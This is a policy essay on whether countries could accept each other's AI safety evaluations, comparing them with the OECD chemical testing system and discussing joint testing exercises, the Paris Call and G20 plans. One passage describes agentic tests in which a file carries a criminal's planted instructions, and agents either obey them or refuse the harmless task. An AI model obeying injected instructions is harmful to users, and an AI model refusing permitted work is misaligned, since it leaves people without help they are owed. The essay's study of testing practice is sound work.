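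These recommendations are for outside evaluators, but developers run many of the tests reported in their own system cards. The network does not specify how long to keep the logs. It also does not recommend a study director, a separate quality assurance unit or a master schedule, so if someone deleted a test's logs, an auditor might never learn of the test.

### Who would inspect the evaluators

In the OECD system, a national monitoring authority inspects laboratories it does not run. The government AI institutes mostly run tests themselves, so they are more like the laboratories than the monitoring authorities. Nobody has the job of visiting the British institute to check its reports against its transcripts on behalf of Japan or Canada.

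The institutes may also lack a secure right to test models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK institute cannot compel a company to share a model. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. The EU's AI Office can legally require developers to give it access, but it has no power to inspect another government's institute.

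Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK Accreditation Service could certify private firms that evaluate AI. This might be a practical way to provide inspectors, because accreditation bodies already inspect GLP laboratories in some countries. However, the suggestion is mainly about helping British firms win contracts. A Japanese regulator would have little reason to trust the certificate until foreign experts had examined how the accreditation body worked, as OECD evaluators do for chemical safety testing.

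### What the institutes learned by testing together

The network's members do have some experience of each other's work, because they have carried out three joint testing exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, October to November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Three public tests: arithmetic, reading and general knowledge in many languages | The US, the UK and Singapore |
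| Second | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts in each of ten languages, on crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards | Singapore, with separate tests by Japan and Australia |
| Third | Two unnamed models acting as agents | 158 tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, and a separate set of hacking tests | Singapore led on fraud and leaks, with variations by France and South Korea, and the UK led on hacking |

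In the pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes compared how the three teams had set up their tests. The teams recorded choices such as how much randomness they allowed in the model's answers and how long an answer could be, and they tried two software packages, Inspect and Moonshot. They found that small differences in method could change the results considerably, even on ordinary tests of school subjects.

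*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, in which Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan repeated the Japanese test and Australia repeated the Mandarin Chinese test, using the same settings in slightly different computing environments to see how much the environment mattered. Staff at each institute then judged whether the answers were acceptable, and their verdicts took precedence over the AI grader's. Safeguards tended to be slightly weaker in other languages than in English, with results within about 10 to 15 percent of the English ones.

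Vij and colleagues also explain why such results can differ without dishonesty. Literal translations made some prompts odd or confusing, and the people judging the answers sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same answer again. The published results came from a single run in each language, although the team had repeated a few tests and found them consistent enough. According to the network's guidance, companies hosting the same model may compress it or limit how much text it can handle at once. Two institutes might therefore believe they had tested the same model when one had used a weaker copy. The GLP duty to prove what was tested would help prevent this mistake.

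*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which each agent could use simulated tools for actions such as reading files and sending money. The AI Security Institute reports that the agents passed about 40 percent of the fraud and leakage tasks in English. The best result in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. In the earlier exercise, which used conversations, the best results were about 99 percent, though the models and tasks were different.

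These pass rates are hard to use without the transcripts. In some tasks, an agent had to do something harmless, such as read a file, but the file contained a criminal's instructions. The agent failed if it obeyed the criminal or refused the harmless task. Suppose an agent did 50 of 100 such tasks safely, refused 30 and obeyed the criminal in 20. Its pass rate would be 50 percent, but it would have done harm in only 20 percent. A bank regulator might care most about how often the agent did harm, and a ministry buying office software about how often it did the task safely. With the transcripts, each could calculate the figure it needed.

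The exercises provide less evidence about whether one country could trust another's institute, because the institutes mostly divided up the work and only occasionally ran the same test as each other. The US took part in the pilot but is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise.

### What governments promised in November 2026

Governments and the UN backed three international initiatives on AI safety in November 2026. None would require a country to accept another country's results.

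The most detailed is the Paris Call of 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the full text. The first signers were nine governments, including Canada, France, Japan and the UK, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The US and China were not among them. The signers promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, and agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository, which could include testing tools and results. They recognise that NAAIMES can help make results more comparable.

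This would make a French evaluation easier for Canada to read and reuse, but Canada could still ignore it. Developers must comply with safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", so an authority may recognise foreign standards but does not have to. Developers also promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the French group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power.

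Two weeks later, President Macron put the number of signers at 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he also argued that access to markets should depend on accepting the declaration's principles. This would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate, much as drug approval does for drug companies.

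At the Barbados summit that Macron addressed by video on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for talks on a global framework that would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. He wanted countries to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. Mutual acceptance would first require common methods, but agreeing on them would not oblige countries to accept each other's results. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue the idea.

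The third initiative is still only a plan. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out what British prime minister Andy Burnham hopes to achieve when the UK leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants a "Manchester Compact" with four safeguards, one of which is that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries. In October, the institute had said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers, but hoped that good practice could later inform formal standards.

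Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the British plan needs the support of the US and China. American support looks doubtful. Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (2026) reported in September that Washington would press the G20 not to create new bodies to govern AI. Using an existing organisation such as the OECD might avoid the American objection, but China is not a member.

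### What a country could agree to accept

Most governments don't demand any evaluation before a developer releases a general-purpose AI model, so they have no requirement that a foreign test could satisfy. The EU is the main exception. Its AI Office could, for example, let a test by the Japanese institute count towards the outside evaluation that the Code of Practice expects. Agreements on AI would probably start with a few such requirements and grow as more countries passed laws.

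In the closest equivalent to the OECD system, each country would accept the other's raw records and judge the risk for itself. Japan would accept that a British test had happened as recorded in the logs, but it could rescore the transcripts and set its own limit. If the model broke into the simulated network in 12 of 200 attempts, Britain might consider that 6 percent rate tolerable and Japan might not. The two countries would not have to agree on what is dangerous, which is probably the hardest thing to negotiate.

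Records are quick to send, and if they included the model's hash, Japan could tell that an old result did not cover a changed model. Many institutes could also read one another's logs with little work, because several already use the UK's Inspect software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

Secrecy is a bigger problem, because a transcript in which a model explains how to make a biological weapon is dangerous in itself, and test questions lose their value if they leak. The Canadian institute has argued that evaluators should be open about their purpose and methods but withhold such details. A government could limit access to these transcripts to a few foreign officials with security clearance. If even cleared Japanese officials could not see Britain's transcripts, Japan would have to trust Britain's scoring.

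Rival governments may refuse to share transcripts of sensitive tests. The records of a hacking test reveal how well a country's best model can attack computers and which weaknesses its officials are looking for. The US and China are unlikely to exchange these records, though they might exchange those of less sensitive tests, such as tests of whether a model gives children dangerous medical advice.

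Countries could instead **accept an evaluator's report**. This protects secrets best, because the evaluator can state a conclusion without revealing the tasks. It also suits small countries that have nobody to rescore a transcript. But it requires the most trust, since the reader has only the evaluator's word, so countries would need inspectors and checks by other countries, which AI evaluation still lacks.

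National rivalry is also most damaging here, because a government may be tempted to approve a model from a company that brings it tax revenue or military advantage. Other countries could guard against this by accepting reports only from evaluators in countries with no stake in the developer. But that rule would exclude many of the evaluators with the best access, since the US and China have the strongest reasons to test their own companies' models. A report would also go out of date when the model changed, and readers might not notice unless the report stated exactly which version and test setup it covered.

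The most cautious choice is for countries to accept only tests they run jointly. Each country's experts would see the setup and could object to a weak method before the test began, so they would not need to inspect one another afterwards. This works well for slow-moving questions, such as which kinds of translation weaken a model's safeguards.

Joint testing would be too slow as the usual way to check new models. The pilot took three countries up to two months, with weekly meetings, even though they used existing public tests. Joint testing also shares sensitive tasks with more people, and one participant could delay the result by refusing to agree. Without the US, the group might have to wait until American models were released to test them. It could still test any model whose developer had published the weights, including Chinese models, without the Chinese government's help.

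Joint tests may be more useful for checking the institutes than for checking new models. Every few months, each institute could run the same hacking test on the same unchanged open-weight model. If the model's true success rate were 30 percent and each institute made 400 attempts, about 95 percent of properly run tests would produce a rate between 25.5 and 34.5 percent. An institute that reported 15 percent would have to find out why. Consistently sound results would give other countries a reason to accept an institute's records of newer models, and these checks would happen far more often than the OECD's evaluations every ten years. They would not expose an institute that tested the reference model properly and then lied about a new one, so someone would still have to audit real studies.

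### Cheap tests, expensive access

Countries had a strong financial reason to accept each other's chemical data, but that reason is weak for AI evaluations. At $50 an attempt, the hypothetical hacking test costs $10,000. If ten countries relied on one test instead of each running their own, they would save $90,000 in total, which is hardly enough to justify an international agreement.

Access may cost much more than running the test. An outside team may need a secure connection, a legal agreement, help from the developer's engineers and a version of the model without its normal safeguards. If all this costs $500,000 per country, relying on one country's test would save the other nine $4.5 million on access, 50 times what they saved on running the test.

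Separate evaluations by each country would also increase the risk of theft and cause delays. If each separate connection carried a 1 percent chance that someone would steal the model, ten would carry a chance of almost 10 percent. If ten countries evaluated the model in turn, each taking the 20 business days that the EU's Code suggests, they would need about nine months. At the recent pace, the developer would have released two more major models by then.

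Countries can share access without accepting each other's results. A developer could provide one secure site where ten institutes ran their own tests at the same time. This would avoid most of the expense and the extra risk of theft, and each institute would still reach its own conclusion. An agreement on which foreign evaluators may enter, what security checks they must pass and what they may take away might therefore save more than an agreement to accept each other's test results.

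The government of the country that hosts a shared site could shut the others out. The UK institute's 17-day loss of access shows that this can happen even between close allies. A second site in another country would reduce the risk, although the developer's own government might still forbid the company to use it.

### One accepted result or several independent ones

If tests are cheap, mutual acceptance would save countries little money, and several independent evaluations may be worth more than one that every country accepts. For example, if a single evaluation misses a dangerous ability 30 percent of the time, three independent ones would all miss it only about 3 percent of the time.

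The weak point in this argument is its assumption that the evaluations are independent. Institutes that use the same public tasks, software and AI grader will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the shared method could not detect the ability in 20 percent of cases, and in the rest each evaluation independently missed it one time in eight. A single evaluation would miss the ability 30 percent of the time, and three would all miss it about 20 percent of the time. A fourth or fifth repeat would hardly help, whereas one test with a different method might find the ability.

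Skilled evaluators are also scarce, so if five institutes repeat one hacking test, nobody may have time to check whether the model can help make a biological weapon. More tests also produce more false alarms. If each of five evaluations had a 5 percent chance of wrongly reporting a danger, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 23 percent. Governments that had not agreed beforehand how to treat conflicting results could pick the result they liked.

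Mutual acceptance could free evaluators from repeating each other's tests. If Japan accepted the records of Britain's hacking test, Japan's own institute could instead give the model more time, use other tools or test for another danger. The agreement would have to preserve Japan's right to run these additional tests.

Countries could also promise to act on each other's evidence of danger while remaining free to doubt each other's evidence of safety. One genuine transcript of a break-in outweighs any number of evaluations that found none, because a better test setup might have produced one. A government could abuse this rule by fabricating evidence against a foreign rival's model. But evidence of danger is easier to check than evidence of safety, because another institute with access to the same version can restart the model from the transcript and see whether it breaks in again.
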